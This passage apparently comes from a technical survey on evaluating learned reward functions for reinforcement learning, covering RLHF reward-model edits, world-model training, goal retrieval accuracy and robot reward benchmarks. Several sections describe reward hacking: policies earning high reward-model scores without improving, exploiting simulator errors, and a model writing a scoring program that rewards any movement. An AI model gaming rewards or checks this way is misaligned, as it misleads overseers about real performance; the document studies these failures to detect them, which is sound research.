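Here C is the compute spent so far, R₀ the starting score, A the score the run approaches with more compute, C_mid the compute at which it has made half of its total gain, and B the steepness. In an invented example, two runs start at 0 with B = 1. The first has A = 0.5 and C_mid = 1,000 GPU-hours, and the second has A = 0.7 and C_mid = 4,000 GPU-hours. After 1,000 GPU-hours the first run leads, 0.25 to 0.14, but after 16,000 it trails, 0.47 to 0.56. Khatri and colleagues saw this kind of reversal between real training methods.

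Fitting the curve to the early part of a run can reveal the higher ceiling in advance. In the experiments, the first 8,000 GPU-hours predicted the score at 16,000 well, and the first 50,000 predicted the score at 100,000. This worked for stable training methods, and it saved half the compute rather than nine tenths. The training problems were maths questions with checkable answers, so the reward was essentially correct. With a learned reward, true performance can fall late in training, as it did in the glucose-monitoring task. The curve cannot predict such a fall because it only rises and levels off.

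Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, measured how misleading a short training run can be as a test of a reward model. They note that a run takes hundreds of GPU-hours, so teams test most changes to a reward model with short runs or none. They edited a reward model to reward features such as headings and lists more or less, then trained policies on the edited versions from six starting points. For each policy they measured the "rent", the amount by which the original reward model's score exceeds the score from two stronger reward models. High rent means the policy has learned to score well on the reward model without getting better.

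Researchers ranked six edits to a reward model by their effect on rent at around step 25 and again near step 200. The rank correlation between the two rankings was −0.77, where −1 would be an exact reversal, so someone who stopped after 30 steps would have preferred mostly the wrong edits. The late ranking also reversed when they gave all the edited models the same spread of scores, and when they used a different training algorithm. But when they replaced the reward model with one of three better ones, which is closer to what engineers do, the order of the three stayed the same throughout.

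Six edits and three replacements are too few to estimate how often short runs are misleading. The policies moved furthest from their starting point after edits that lowered the value of headings, and Wang and colleagues recommend tracking this distance during training. Running at least the two leading candidates to full length is a precaution that takes little compute.

### Training in a learned simulator

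A learned simulator, or world model, is a network that predicts what a camera will see after each action. A policy can train inside it without a robot. This saves the most robot time if one world model serves many goals, which is plausible because objects move the same way whatever the goal is.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*. They trained a world model on recordings from 90 simulated tasks and reused it for 40 new ones. A general vision-language model watched each predicted video and gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a new goal required neither a new simulator nor a new reward function. They then built a world model for a physical arm from public robot data and about four hours of recordings in which an operator moved objects around freely. Training in this world model raised the average success rate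 on four new tasks from 50.0% to 71.7%, with 30 real trials per task. The new tasks required the robot only for three demonstrations each and the final test.

The drawback is that the result now depends on the simulator as well as the reward. On ten tasks with unfamiliar objects, the same reward raised the success rate by 0.8 percentage points in the original world model. The gain was 13.8 points after the researchers added ten demonstrations of those tasks to the world model's training data, and 33.4 points after they instead fine-tuned it on 500 recordings. An evaluator who used only the original world model would have concluded that the reward was almost useless.

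A poor simulator may still rank rewards correctly. The researchers also trained policies on two other rewards, a small classifier fitted to ten demonstrations and the Robometer reward model, whose training data included the test tasks, in both the original world model and the one with ten added demonstrations. By my reckoning from their results, the order of the three rewards was the same in both world models for three of the four groups of tasks. In the fourth, the top two swapped places. They were five points apart each time, a gap that could be chance with 500 test episodes per policy. But the two world models shared most of their training data, so this is little evidence of how well the rankings would agree with those from a real robot.

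Learned simulators also add a new way to get reward without doing the task, since a policy can find actions that succeed only because the world model predicts their effects wrongly. To catch this, the researchers replayed the actions of each apparently successful attempt with new random noise in the world model, and discarded the attempt if the second video showed a failure. On long tasks, this increased the gain from 10.6 to 15.6 points. This check can't catch an error that the world model makes every time, so the final test of the policy has to take place outside the simulator.

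### One policy for all the goals

Training one policy on all the goals reduces total training time the most, because the number of runs no longer depends on the number of goals. A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as an input, just as a goal-conditioned reward does, so a single run can train it on every goal. The example with 8 rewards and 5 seeds then needs 40 runs instead of 2,000. Each run takes longer because the policy has more to learn, but the total time is usually still much shorter.

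One network now has to learn every goal. Training on one goal can disturb what the network has learned about another, and goals that rarely come up get little practice. If the policy walks to the blue room when told to but doesn't walk to the yellow one when told to, the reward for the yellow room may still be correct, and a policy trained only for that room might have learned to reach it easily. This is a confound, because a low score can come from a wrong reward or from a policy that fails to generalise across goals.

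An early example is AGILE, a method from *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018). The agent moved coloured blocks around a small grid to follow any of 990 possible instructions, such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. The reward model learned to distinguish examples of completed instructions from the states the agent reached, while a single policy trained on the reward model's output. The policy succeeded 99.5% of the time.

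A control policy trained on the true reward reached 99.9%. This shows that a shared policy can learn all these goals, and the small difference between the two policies' scores leaves little room for serious errors in the learned reward. But the control reached this score only when it was also trained to predict rewards. Without that extra training, it learned less easily than the policy trained on the learned reward. If that version had been the only control, the learned reward would have looked better than the true one.

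The confound appeared when the researchers changed the grid so that red squares could not move. Success on instructions that mentioned a red square fell from 98% to 52%, although nearly all of them were still possible. When the researchers froze the reward model and continued training the policy on its output, success rose to 69.3%. Because the reward model had not changed, at least 17 points of the loss were due to the policy. The remaining gap could be due to insufficient training, errors by the reward model in the new situations, or the few instructions that had become impossible. A control trained on the true reward in the altered grid would have helped to separate these causes.

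In a harder task with 36 instructions, the agent had to arrange blocks into shapes. It succeeded in 92% of episodes with four blocks, but only 24% when there were eight blocks and four were the wrong colour. Bahdanau and colleagues observed that the agent worked towards the right shape but got stuck among the other blocks, which suggests a problem with the policy. They had no control to confirm this because they had deliberately not written a true reward for the task.

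Sharing a policy across goals can also hide a bad reward. In another AGILE experiment, the researchers kept 10% of the instructions out of training, and the policy did as well on these as on the rest. Because the policy had never received a reward for those instructions, the reward model could have been wrong about some of them without affecting the score. Even when training includes a goal with a broken reward, the policy may still succeed at it by using what it learned from related goals. Training a policy on that goal alone would have exposed the error.

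An evaluator can reduce the confound by comparing the shared policy, goal by goal, with a control policy trained on the true reward, then training separate policies for the goals where only the policy trained on the learned reward fails. The evaluator can also measure the reward function separately during the same run. *Language Grounding through Social Interactions and Curiosity-Driven Multi-Goal Learning* (Lair, Colas et al., 2019) did this with a simulated robot arm and 51 goals, each written as a sentence such as "Grasp the magnetic stick". After each episode, a program described what the arm had achieved. A classifier learned from these descriptions to judge whether a state satisfied a goal, and its judgement was the reward for a single policy.

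Every 600 episodes, Lair and colleagues used the true reward to measure the policy's success on all 51 goals. They also tracked the classifier's F1 score, which is high only if the classifier recognises most real successes and seldom reports false ones. A policy trained on the true reward reached 98% success. The policy trained on the learned reward kept up on the easier half of the goals, then fell behind, but eventually learned almost all of them. They attribute the delay to the classifier, which was inaccurate early in training. If a goal has a high F1 score but a low success rate, the policy is probably the cause. The averages are harder to compare, because the F1 score covered only goals that the arm had achieved at least once, so a goal it had never reached lowered the average success rate but didn't count toward the average F1 score.

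## Goal retrieval accuracy and what it misses

Goal retrieval accuracy is the share of states for which a reward function gives its highest reward to the correct goal. Edwards and colleagues introduced it in 2017 as a substitute for training a policy for every goal. It takes very little compute and can cover thousands of goals, but one of their reward functions scored 98% and still produced a bad policy. Training a policy depends on how the reward for a single goal differs between states, which the measure doesn't test.

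### Learning to match states with goals

Edwards and colleagues call their reward a cross-domain perceptual reward because the goal picture comes from outside the agent's environment. They encode the state s and the goal picture g as lists of numbers, and R(s, g) is the dot product of the two lists, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products.

The training data consists of matching pairs, such as a picture of the agent in the blue room and a hand sign for the letter B. Each training example combines two random pairs, (s₁, g₁) and (s₂, g₂), in a hinge loss:

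L = max(0, R(s₂, g₁) − R(s₁, g₁) + 1) + max(0, R(s₁, g₂) − R(s₁, g₁) + 1)

Suppose the blue room gets a reward of 5 with the sign for blue. If the yellow room gets 4.5 with the same sign, the first term is 4.5 − 5 + 1 = 0.5, so training pushes the two rewards further apart. If the blue room gets 3 with the sign for yellow, the second term is 0, because the matching pair's reward is already more than 1 higher.

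The loss comes from *Unsupervised Learning of Spoken Language with Visual Context* (Harwath, Torralba and Glass, 2016), which used it to match photographs with spoken captions. Edwards and colleagues replaced the part designed for audio with a general image network, so the goal could be any picture, including a picture of a sound. They still had to train a separate reward function for each kind of goal picture.

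### The maze and music tasks

The mazes had random layouts of one to three rooms, coloured green, blue or yellow, and the agent could move up, down, left or right. The hand signs for the target rooms came from an existing set of sign-language photos. For the spoken version, the researchers recorded one command for each colour and varied the pitch to make more examples. The speech results therefore show little about how well the reward would work with a new speaker.

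In the music task, the agent played notes on a synthesised piano, and the state was a spectrogram of what it had played. The goal was a song, given either as a spectrogram of a guitar playing it or as sheet music. Each note was a whole or half note. If no note crosses a bar line, each bar has 7 + 7² = 56 possibilities, so there are 56⁴ (about 9.8 million) four-bar songs.

### How the measure works

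To compute goal retrieval accuracy, the evaluator takes a state that was not in the training data, calculates its reward under every candidate goal, and checks whether the correct goal gives the highest reward. For example, a picture of the blue room counts as a success if its reward is 5 with the sign for blue, 3 with the sign for yellow and 1 with the sign for green.

Separate encoders for states and goals reduce the computation needed to measure retrieval accuracy. To score 5,000 states against the 2,401 songs that contain only whole notes, the evaluator runs each state and each song through its network once, for 7,401 runs in total. Each of the 12 million rewards is then a dot product, and a modern GPU can calculate all of them in well under a second. A network that took the state and the song together would have to run 12 million times. In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement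 Learning*, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) save computation the same way during training by encoding 256 goals and 256 state-action pairs, then scoring every combination.

The table gives the accuracy on the 5,000 unseen pairs and the results of training policies for the two goals in each task.

| Goal given as | Chance | Goal retrieval accuracy | Trained policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand sign | 0.342 | 0.980 | Good for the green room, poor for the blue room |
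| Spoken command | 0.342 | 0.986 | Good for both rooms |
| Guitar recording | 0.002 | 0.904 | Good on the first song, worse on the second |
| Sheet music | 0.002 | 0.888 | Good on the first song, worse than random on the second |

Chance is about one in three for the mazes because there are three colours. For the songs it is 0.002, so each state probably had several hundred candidates, which makes an accuracy of 0.888 impressive.

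The researchers also tested a reward that needs a target picture from the agent's own environment. It encodes the target and the current state with the same network and returns the negative distance between the two encodings. Its accuracy is automatically 1.0, since the distance from a picture to itself is 0.

### The policies trained on these rewards

In the maze, Edwards and colleagues measured the percentage of time the agent spent in the correct room, because they wanted it to go there and stay. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps and did not end when the agent reached the goal, because ending it then would have required knowing where the goal was.

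The hand-sign and speech rewards differed by 0.6 percentage points in goal retrieval accuracy, or about 30 of the 5,000 pairs. Yet policies trained on the speech reward did well for both rooms, while those trained on the hand-sign reward did well for only one. Edwards and colleagues concluded that goal retrieval accuracy should not be the only measure of a reward.

To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers placed the agent in every part of the maze and drew a heat map of the rewards. The correct room had the highest reward under both kinds of goal, but the hand-sign reward also gave intermediate values in the hallways. The researchers suggest that the agent settled for these. This is plausible, but they did not test it by removing the hallway rewards and training again.

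The music results cannot have the same explanation, because Edwards and colleagues rewarded the agent only once, at the end of the song, to prevent it from collecting reward in a loop. They point out that the second song had more notes and that sheet music is probably harder to match with piano sounds than a guitar recording is. They expected the policies to improve as goal retrieval accuracy improved.

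### Why the measure cannot detect the error

There is a more general reason to doubt that higher accuracy would be enough. The following argument is not in their paper. Take any reward function R(s, g) and add a number b(s) that depends on the state but not on the goal:

R′(s, g) = R(s, g) + b(s)

For a given state, adding b(s) raises the reward for every goal by the same amount. The goal with the highest reward stays the same, so goal retrieval accuracy does too, however large b(s) is and however many states the test includes. But an agent with a fixed goal chooses between states, and b(s) can give the wrong state a higher reward. Unlike potential shaping, b(s) does not generally cancel out along a route.

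Suppose that γ is 0.9 and the agent stands at a spot in the hallway ten steps from the blue room. The blue room is worth 1 per step and the squares on the way there are worth 0. If b(s) adds 0.6 at the agent's current spot, staying there forever returns

0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.9² × 0.6 + … = 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6

Walking to the blue room and staying there returns

0.9¹⁰ × 1 / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 3.5

The best policy under this reward is to stay in the hallway, even though the blue room has the highest reward.

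The table compares this error with two others, in a maze where the yellow room is also ten steps from the agent's start. Each pair of numbers gives the reward when the goal is blue, then when it is yellow. Accuracy is measured on pictures of the two rooms.

| | Accurate reward | 0.6 added at the hallway spot | 5 added in the yellow room | 5 added whenever the goal is blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue room | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 6 / 0 |
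| Yellow room | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 5 / 6 | 5 / 1 |
| Hallway spot | 0 / 0 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 0 |
| **Goal retrieval accuracy** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| **Best policy when the goal is blue** | Goes to blue | Stays in the hallway | Goes to yellow | Goes to blue |

The last column shows that the accuracy can also be low for a good reward. Adding 5 to every state when the goal is blue makes the yellow room look like a match for blue, so the accuracy falls to 50%. But the agent gets the extra 5 wherever it goes, so its best policy doesn't change.

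Hinge-loss training makes the error in the yellow room unlikely. With the blue goal, the yellow room has a reward of 5 and the blue room has 1, so the first term of the loss is 5 − 1 + 1 = 5, and training would reduce it. The loss does not penalize the hallway error, because the training pictures show only goals and a hallway is never a goal. An evaluator also could not fix the measure by adding hallway pictures to the test, because a hallway has no correct goal to retrieve.

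### When a hallway reward does damage

If the reward is h per step in a hallway, 1 per step in a room d steps away, and 0 on the squares in between, the agent stays in the hallway when h exceeds γᵈ. With h = 0.6 and γ = 0.9, the agent walks to a room four steps away but not to one five steps away. With γ = 0.99, it walks up to 50 steps. A reward with this error can therefore train a good policy for a nearby room and a bad one for a distant room, which might be why the hand-sign reward worked for only one of the two goals.

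The agent can also get stuck in the hallway when walking to the room would be better. Early in training, it quickly finds the hallway reward but may rarely reach the room, so it has little experience of the higher reward there. Edwards and colleagues may have meant this when they wrote that hallway rewards can lead to "locally suboptimal policies".

They argue that the distance-based reward avoids the problem because it is never above 0, so the agent cannot gain by going in circles. I think this is only partly right. Subtracting 1 from every reward in the hallway example makes them all 0 or less. Staying in the hallway then returns −4 and walking to the room returns about −6.5, so the agent still prefers to stay, because subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change which behavior is best in a task that never ends. Negative rewards may still help the agent explore, because if its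 initial estimates are close to 0, places it has already tried will look worse than places it hasn't.

A b(s) error could also affect the songs. Suppose the sheet-music reward gives one piano recording a high score whatever the goal is. An agent maximizing this reward may learn to play that song every time, while goal retrieval accuracy stays the same. Nobody has checked whether this happened with the second song.

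### The same problem in choosing actions

Researchers who train agents with contrastive learning have run into the same ambiguity. Contrastive learning trains a network to give matching pairs higher scores than mismatched ones. In the method of Eysenbach and colleagues, the network scores how likely an action is to lead to a goal, and the agent picks the action with the highest score. One version of the training loss, InfoNCE, asks the network to pick out the goal that followed a given state and action from a set of random goals. The best possible score is then

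f(s, a, g) = log( p(g | s, a) / (p(g) · c(s, a)) )

Here p(g | s, a) is the probability of reaching g after taking action a in state s, with later states counting for less, and p(g) is how common g is overall. The function c(s, a) can be anything, because it changes the scores of all goals equally.

Suppose going left leads to the blue room with probability 0.8 and the yellow room with probability 0.2, while going right leads to them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Left is the better way to reach blue. But if c is 2 for left and 1 for right, an agent trying to reach blue compares 0.8/2 = 0.4 for left with 0.6/1 = 0.6 for right, and goes right. The training loss cannot correct this, because blue is still four times as likely as yellow after going left.

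Eysenbach and colleagues solve this by adding a loss penalty that keeps c close to 1. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026), on safe robot navigation, keeps this kind of penalty. *FOCA* (2026), which adapts general robot models to new tasks, also warns that such scores need normalising before an agent can use them to choose actions.

Another solution is to reverse the network's task. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the network a goal and trains it to pick out the state and action that led there. This loss leaves a different ambiguity in the scores, which can shift by a number that depends only on the goal. The shift doesn't affect the choice of action because it changes the scores of all actions equally. The method still penalizes the size of the scores.

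### Training on states that are not goals

Edwards and colleagues propose training the reward function on random states as well as goal pictures. One way to do this is to add a term to the hinge loss for a random state u:

max(0, R(u, g₁) − R(s₁, g₁) + 1)

This loss penalises a hallway whose reward comes within 1 of the correct room's reward. The random states must not include the goal, or training will push down the reward there. A margin of 1 may also be too small. If the room's reward is 5 and the hallway's is 4, the loss is zero, but the agent may still stay in the hallway.

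Random states may include few near misses, which are often the hardest cases. Modern vision-language models still get some of them wrong. Lee and colleagues show one giving the maximum score to a robot that was holding a toy monkey above a towel instead of placing it on the towel. *IntentScore* (2026), a reward model for agents that operate computers, therefore trains on near misses. One loss trains it to match actions with situations, but this teaches it only which actions are relevant. A second loss trains it to rank the correct action above labelled mistakes and above actions from neighbouring steps of the same task, which are plausible but come at the wrong time.

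### Ranking states for each goal

An evaluator can also change the test to compare states. For each goal, the evaluator collects states that achieve it and states that do not, then calculates how often a state from the first group gets a higher reward than one from the second. Adding a number to the reward that depends only on the goal leaves this score unchanged, but adding b(s) can lower it. In a grid of rewards with a row for each state and a column for each goal, goal retrieval accuracy compares rewards within a row, and this test compares them within a column. The only extra computation is encoding the states that are not goals.

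Harwath and colleagues had already tested both directions on 1,000 photographs and their captions. With the variant that did best at image search, the correct photograph was among the top ten for 30.9% of captions, and the correct caption was among the top ten for 29.1% of photographs. Edwards and colleagues tested only the equivalent of finding a caption for a photograph. Searching in the other direction would not have been enough either, because every image in such a test matches some goal, and the collection also has to include images that match none, such as hallways.

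Even with hallways, ranking would catch only some of the errors. In the table above, it detects the error in the yellow room, which has a higher reward than the blue room when the goal is blue. It misses the hallway error because 0.6 is less than 1. The heat maps suggest that the hand-sign reward would also have passed, because the correct room had the highest reward.

The evaluator therefore has to check the size of the gap too. Let r be the reward in the goal room, h the reward at some other spot, d the number of steps between them and m the reward on each square along the way. Staying at that spot is better than walking to the room if

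h − m > γᵈ(r − m)

With γ = 0.9, m = 0 and r = 1, a spot ten steps away passes only if its reward is below 0.35. This check requires a map of the maze but not a training run. In a maze small enough to map, the evaluator could calculate the best policy for every goal directly from the rewards, which would also reveal loops between several squares.

### Changing the reward itself

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, use a reward in which b(s) cancels out. They start with the similarity R(s, g) between an image and a written goal, calculated with separate encoders, and convert it into a probability over all candidate goals:

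p(g | s) = exp(R(s, g)/τ) / Σ exp(R(s, g′)/τ)

The sum runs over the candidate goals g′, and τ is a constant that controls how concentrated the probability is on the best match. The agent gets a reward of 1 if p(g | s) exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Adding b(s) to every similarity multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, so the reward does not change. The episode ends as soon as the agent gets a reward of 1, so it cannot collect the reward repeatedly.

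A hallway can still pass the threshold if it resembles one goal more than the others, even if it is a poor match for all three. Suppose its similarity is 0.3 to blue and 0 to yellow and green. With τ = 0.1, the probability of blue is e³/(e³ + 2) ≈ 0.91. The agent would then get its reward and end the episode in the hallway.

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied how much damage such false positives do. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent had to fetch a key and leave the room, their learned reward function rewarded it even for falling off cliffs. They then built two artificial reward functions. One omitted the reward at some of the correct places, and the other gave a single extra reward of 0.1 at some of the wrong places. The extra rewards harmed the agents more than the missing ones did. The tasks had very sparse rewards, which Huang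 and colleagues acknowledge may exaggerate the effect.

Their remedy is to give a reward of 1 only once, when the similarity exceeds a high threshold set using known successes. In a navigation task, this raised the scores of agents trained on two learned rewards from 12.4 to 31.2 and from 19.4 to 29.7. Agents with no learned reward scored 24.9, so both original rewards had lowered scores. The change made almost no difference in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards were already rare. In the hallway example, giving the reward only once removes the incentive to stay forever, but if the hallway passes the threshold, the agent has no further reward to collect in the room.

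Baumli and colleagues also tested their reward directly on recorded trajectories from a simulated house. They measured precision, the share of rewards given for real successes, and recall, the share of real successes that received a reward. A false reward in a hallway lowers precision, so this test can detect an error that goal retrieval accuracy misses. Larger models achieved better combinations of precision and recall, and their rewards also produced better policies.

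## Accuracy on labelled episodes across many robot tasks

Goal retrieval accuracy requires only a matching goal for each state, but most tests of robot reward models use human labels. People watch recorded episodes and label how well the robot carried out its instruction, and the evaluator compares these labels with the reward model's scores. Since the model takes the instruction as an input, one collection of episodes can cover hundreds of tasks. Memmel and colleagues paid about 3.5 cents per episode to score videos with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general vision-language model from Google, so scoring 2,831 episodes would cost about $100.

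### Success labels, precision and recall

The simplest label is whether the robot succeeded. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) turned each label into a question about a video, such as whether the robot had inserted a medium gear, and fine-tuned a vision-language model to answer yes or no. This worked for a simulated house, a real robot arm and videos of people's daily activities. In the first two settings, the model beat reward models built for that setting when the task wording or camera view was new.

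Successes and failures were unequal in number, so Du and colleagues measured balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of successes scored "yes" + share of failures scored "no")

If 10 of 100 episodes are successes, a model that labels every episode a failure has an ordinary accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing. The weakness of balanced accuracy is that it treats false successes and missed successes as equally bad. Precision and recall measure the two errors separately. False successes lower precision, the share of rewards that go to real successes, while missed successes lower recall, the share of real successes that get a reward.

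Wang and colleagues, who trained robot policies inside a world model, argue that a reward model needs high precision and just enough recall to provide a useful signal. This follows from their training algorithm, which runs eight attempts at the same task, gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and makes the policy more likely to repeat attempts with above-average rewards. Suppose all eight attempts fail, but the reward model scores one as a success. That attempt's reward is then about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, so training pushes the policy strongly towards a failure. If one attempt succeeds and the reward model misses it, all eight rewards are 0 and the algorithm discards the group, which wastes data but doesn't push the policy in the wrong direction. A missed success does more harm when other attempts in the group receive a reward, because training then pushes the policy away from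 the success.

A precision figure can be misleading because it depends on how many of the test episodes are successes. If the policy succeeds in a share p of episodes, and the reward model has recall R and wrongly rewards a share f of failures, then

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)f)

With recall R = 0.9 and false positive rate f = 0.05, precision is 95% on a test set where half the episodes are successes. For a policy that succeeds 5% of the time, precision falls to 49%, so more than half of the rewards go to failures. Policies usually start training with a low success rate, which is when correct rewards matter most. An evaluator can measure R and f on labelled episodes, then use the starting policy's success rate as p to calculate precision.

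One of the reward models in the world-model study, a small classifier fitted to ten demonstrations per group of tasks, had to trade precision for recall. It originally counted an episode as a success only if its predicted probability of success was at least 0.9, and almost no episode passed. The researchers lowered the threshold to 0.5 so that the policy would receive some rewards. Training in the original world model then reduced the policy's average success rate from 43.4% to 31.7%.

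Wang and colleagues also measured the precision and recall of two larger reward models on about 10,000 simulator episodes for each group of ten tasks. On the tasks with unfamiliar objects, the general model Qwen3-VL had 90.6% precision and 91.8% recall, and the specialised model Robometer was slightly better on both. On the tasks with new goals, Qwen3-VL fell to 61.1% and 24.5%, and Robometer to 27.5% and 8.9%. The researchers also trained policies with each reward model in two versions of the world model. In three of the four comparisons across these two task groups, the reward model with higher precision and recall produced the better policy. The exception was on the new goals in runs without the replay check for simulator errors, where Robometer raised the success rate by 9.6 percentage points and Qwen3-VL by 4.6. A reward model with 27.5% precision on recorded episodes can evidently still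 improve a policy, at least when the policy trains on generated videos that may differ from the recordings.

### Progress labels and average error

A success label gives the same score to a robot that never moved and one that dropped the object just short of its target. Lee and colleagues tested whether more detailed labels make better training rewards. They used three simulated robot-arm tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can and placing a square nut on a peg. The simulator labelled episodes in three ways: success or failure, a progress score between 0 and 1, and the same score divided into five levels. The researchers fine-tuned a vision-language model on each type of label and used its predictions as the reward for improving a pretrained policy, with three seeds per task.

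Policies trained on either kind of learned progress score improved nearly as fast as policies trained on the true success signal. Policies trained on the learned success signal did much worse. Since the true success signal worked well, the problem was in learning to predict it, possibly because a wrong success prediction turns a reward of 0 into 1 or the reverse, while a wrong progress prediction is often off by only one level. Lee and colleagues chose the five-level score for their benchmark because people can label it more consistently than a continuous one. A score of 1 means no progress towards the goal, 3 means the robot missed a major requirement or several requirements, 4 means it missed one minor requirement, and 5 means it met them all.

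They measure a reward model by its mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap between the predicted score r̂ᵢ and the label rᵢ over N episodes:

MAE = (1/N) Σ |r̂ᵢ − rᵢ|

The main weakness of this measure is that it doesn't distinguish mistakes that would mislead a policy from those that wouldn't. Suppose six episodes are labelled 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A strict reward model scores them 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. A second model scores five correctly but gives a 5 to one of the complete failures. Both have an MAE of 0.67. The strict model never scores a worse episode above a better one, so a policy that maximises its score still does the task properly, but a policy trained on the second model can get the top score by failing.

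Real reward models make large mistakes of this kind. Lee and colleagues show two episodes in which a robot was supposed to pull out a drawer. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained on robot data, gave a score of 5 to the episode where the drawer stayed closed and 2 to the one where the robot opened it. The model's description of the failed episode had the gripper closing around the handle and dragging the box. It apparently filled in what usually happens in such videos.

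### Making failures out of successes

Public robot datasets contain mostly successful demonstrations, because their main use is training policies by imitation. A reward model that gives every episode a 5 would look very accurate on them. Lee and colleagues therefore created failed episodes from the successful ones in two ways.

Counterfactual relabelling keeps the video and changes the instruction. GPT-5 mini, a small general model from OpenAI, describes the video and plans new instructions that the robot's behaviour satisfies only partly or not at all. A second language model writes one instruction for each score from 1 to 4, and GPT-5 mini rejects the set if the scores do not fit. For example, if a robot has put a pepper in a pot on the stove, the video is a partial success for an instruction to put the pepper on the shelf, because the robot moved the pepper, and a complete failure for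 an instruction to clean the pot.

The other method, clipping, keeps the instruction and cuts the video short, so it ends before the robot finishes the task. Relabelling, like goal retrieval, tests whether the score changes when the instruction does. Clipping tests whether a better outcome gets a higher score under the same instruction, which is the comparison that matters for training a policy.

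The dataset also includes episodes from RoboArena, a project where people run robot policies in many places and score the results, so its failures are real. Of the 54,135 examples in the full dataset, 2,831 form the test set, called RoboRewardBench. The test examples come from 14 types of robot, and none of their task descriptions appear in the training data. A person checked every test example and discarded those with an unjustified score.

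Lee and colleagues scored 22 vision-language models on this benchmark, including two they had fine-tuned on their own training data, RoboReward 4B and 8B (4 and 8 billion parameters). The table shows the MAE of seven of the 22 models.

| Model | Whole benchmark | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
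| Qwen3-VL 8B (starting point for RoboReward 8B) | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B (last of 22) | 1.607 | 1.443 |

General models have since caught up. By November 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached an error of 0.63 at its highest reasoning setting, and Memmel and colleagues got the same error from GPT-6 Astra with their two-step D&A method.

The overall score gives equal weight to 23 groups of test episodes, divided by source. RoboArena supplies 1,000 of the 2,831 episodes but counts no more than a group of 19 episodes from a wheelchair-mounted arm. In every group except RoboArena, all the failures are relabelled or clipped successes, so these groups contain no real failures such as a robot knocking something over or picking up the wrong object.

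In an ablation, removing all manufactured failures from the training data raised RoboReward 4B's MAE on the whole benchmark from 0.845 to 1.450. Removing only the clipped videos raised it to 1.075. On RoboArena, however, the model did about as well without manufactured failures (0.797) as with them (0.806). Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena's failures cover too few scenes and robots to teach a general reward model. That may be right, but the model may also have learned to recognise the kind of failure their procedure produces. The benchmark cannot separate these explanations, because RoboArena is its only source of real failures and uses only one type of robot.

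The labelling may also favour GPT-5 mini. It helped select which examples to keep, and the human checker saw its reasons before accepting or rejecting a score. GPT-5 mini came second in the ranking, well ahead of the larger GPT-5. On RoboArena, where people gave the original scores, it did slightly worse than Qwen3-VL 8B but still beat GPT-5.

### Whether predicted progress rises along a video

Value-order correlation needs no human scores. The evaluator takes a video of an expert completing the task, asks the reward model for a progress score r̂ₜ at each of T moments, and calculates how closely the scores follow the order of time:

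VOC = correlation between (1, 2, …, T) and (r̂₁, r̂₂, …, r̂_T)

The result is 1 if progress rises steadily and −1 if it falls steadily. Every successful demonstration can serve as a test, so an evaluator can apply the measure to very large datasets.

Its main weakness is that it uses only successful videos. A reward model that ignored the picture and returned t/T, the fraction of the video elapsed, would score 1, yet it would also give every failed episode full reward by the end. The measure can also penalise a correct reward, because an expert who drops an object and picks it up again loses progress for a while.

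Experiments in *Robometer* show that this weakness matters in practice. The researchers trained one version of their reward model only to predict progress in expert videos, where the label for each moment was t/T. A second version also learned to pick the better of two episodes, and a third did this with real failures in its training data. They computed Kendall's tau between each version's final scores and the true order of failed, mediocre and successful episodes. The test videos showed scenes, and in some cases robots, that were not in the training data.

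| Training | Value-order correlation | Kendall's tau | Success score minus failure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Progress, comparisons and failures | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Value-order correlation hardly changed, but the gap between success and failure scores quadrupled. On another dataset, a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL had a higher value-order correlation than Robometer (0.73 versus 0.65), but its final scores averaged only 0.008 higher for successes than for failures.

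Memmel and colleagues found something similar when they asked a general model directly for a progress score at each moment. This method had the highest value-order correlation of the six they compared, at 0.95, but it tended to score videos as if the robot would succeed. In one test, they gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and told it that the robot was unfolding one. The model wrote a program that scored how much the picture changed from frame to frame, which would reward any movement.

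Published values are also hard to compare. TOPReward is a method that uses the probability a model assigns to the word "True" when asked whether the robot completed the task. It scored 0.40 in *Robometer* and 0.80 in the study by Memmel and colleagues, although both used the same set of videos and base models of the same size. An evaluator should therefore run every candidate through the same code.

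### Adding pairs from poor episodes

Pairwise order accuracy can include the bad behaviour that expert videos lack. The evaluator collects N pairs of moments, where the true reward of sᵢ⁺ is higher than that of sᵢ⁻, and counts how often the learned reward agrees:

pairwise order accuracy = (number of pairs with r̂(sᵢ⁺) > r̂(sᵢ⁻)) / N

Guessing gives 50% accuracy. This measure ignores the size of the differences and depends heavily on where the pairs come from. If they come from random behaviour, few will show the robot close to finishing, so a high score does not mean the reward can guide a policy all the way to the goal.

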